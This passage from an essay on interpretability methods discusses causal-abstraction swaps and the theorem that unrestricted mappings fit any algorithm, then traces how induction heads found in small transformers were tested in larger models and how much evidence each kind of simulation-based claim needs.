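Swaps in real networks seldom all give the predicted answer, so researchers report the share that do. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, also focused on pairs of examples where the swap changed the output. Otherwise, a network that ignored the swapped part could still look successful.

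A trained network rarely stores each judgement in its own units. One unit might hold *a* + *b* and another *a* − *b*. Neither holds *a* alone, but half their sum is *a*. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of individual units matched the hypothesis, but a rotation of the whole layer, which mixes the units in fixed proportions, revealed the predicted structure. Researchers find such a rotation by training it until the swaps give the right answers.

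### When the mapping does the work

Training the mapping creates a new danger. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the danger becomes a theorem.

If the mapping between a network and an algorithm can be any reversible function, however complicated, then it can be proved that every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, given some mild assumptions. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for every possible answer, each layer has a state that produces it.

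If every input leaves a different state in the network, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from the state and assign it the value the small model would have computed. After a swap, it can select a state that makes the network give the required answer. The mapping then does all the computation, much as a person could make Rule 204 "compute" anything by writing the answer into the starting row.

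Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The small model had a single internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the swaps gave the predicted answer almost every time, including in untrained models with random weights.

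Mappings limited to rotations and similar linear operations did much worse on untrained models. Their scores rose during training, roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. This seems to favour linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't justify the preference formally. Some of the linear scores were higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear mapping may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case which mappings to allow.

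Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. In their view, a complicated mapping still shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control the network's answers. But they think it explains little unless it also predicts what the network does with new inputs. Some mappings do not meet this requirement. In Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, the swaps mostly failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the mapping's training data.

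Developers also need to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, since nobody can test every prompt. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to find the variables behind a model's answers and could then predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. An altered version might give prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear mappings can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. A slightly more flexible mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A convincing test would therefore fix the type of mapping in advance, repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, and use new inputs that differ systematically from the old ones. It would also check whether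 a rival small model scores equally well.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the best example of a mechanism that researchers found in small models and then traced in large ones. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analysing two-layer, attention-only transformers. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Quist" and later reaches "Marta" again. At the position of "Quist", a head in the first layer records that the previous token was "Marta". When "Marta" reappears, a head in the second layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of "Quist" as the next token. A one-layer transformer can't do this, because none of its heads can use another head's output.

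*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The paper defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, and measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed at the same time. Models with one layer showed neither change.

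For small models, the evidence was causal. When Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models also showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. When they switched off individual heads in small attention-only models, they found that the induction heads provided nearly all of the in-context learning. For their larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, but other parts of the network could have changed at that point too.

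Later experiments supported part of the proposal. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) switched off a small share of the induction heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32 per cent, to near chance. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between saved copies of Pythia and likewise found that such heads play a causal role in copying.

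The broader claim has less support. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. In the 12 models studied, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because making better predictions late in a text and learning a task from examples are different abilities.

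The copying mechanism carried over to much larger models, where causal experiments confirmed it, but its importance for in-context learning carried over less well. A two-layer model has few other ways to use earlier text, so induction heads were bound to look more important in it than they are in a model with dozens of layers.

### Four strengths of claim

Researchers can use a simplified simulation to argue that something is possible, check a method, support a hypothesis about a mechanism, or make a numerical forecast. Each of these uses requires stronger evidence about the target system than the one before it.

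One sound example is enough to prove a general claim that something is possible. Cotler and colleagues' automaton shows that universal computation doesn't always bring self-replication, whatever is true of language models. To claim that something is possible in a language model, researchers also have to show that the model has the ingredients the example used. Rule 110, for instance, needs an unlimited row of cells and carefully placed gliders.

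Simulations are especially useful for checking methods, because the right answer is known. A researcher can test a new tool for finding algorithms inside networks on a network that has learned a known rule, and on an untrained network, where the tool should find nothing. Failures are more informative than successes. A tool that finds the same algorithm in a network with random weights deserves little trust when applied to a large language model, while one that works on a small network may still fail on a large one, where many mechanisms overlap. The check is more convincing if the person using the tool doesn't know the answer and the tool keeps working as the networks get larger.

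A hypothesis about a mechanism can come from anywhere, including an automaton, but the evidence for it has to come from the learned system. Researchers need to identify the parts named in the hypothesis, intervene on them, and see the predicted change on inputs they did not use to find those parts. They also need to measure how much of the behaviour the mechanism accounts for, because switching off a part can prove that it contributes to an ability even when other parts of the network produce most of that ability, as the history of induction heads shows.

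Numerical forecasts also need accurate measurements, because small errors in a measurement can cause large errors in the forecast. In the magnet model of opinion, a group can reach unanimity if it has fewer than about *e*^(2*β*) agents. That limit is about 1,100 agents for *β* = 3.5 but only about 400 for *β* = 3, so an error of one-seventh in the measured *β* changes the forecast by a factor of 2.7. The formula also assumes that *β* is constant, but *β* usually fell as groups of language models grew.

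A forecaster should therefore first check that the number doesn't depend on update order, omitted physics or system size, and that it wasn't drawn from too few starting states. The forecast should also include a range and be accurate for cases not used to fit the model. De Marzo and colleagues' estimate of how long groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree partly meets this standard, because they had measured *β* from individual choices. The critical size of a committed minority does not meet it, because that size varied so widely that forecasting it for a new population would require measuring that population first.
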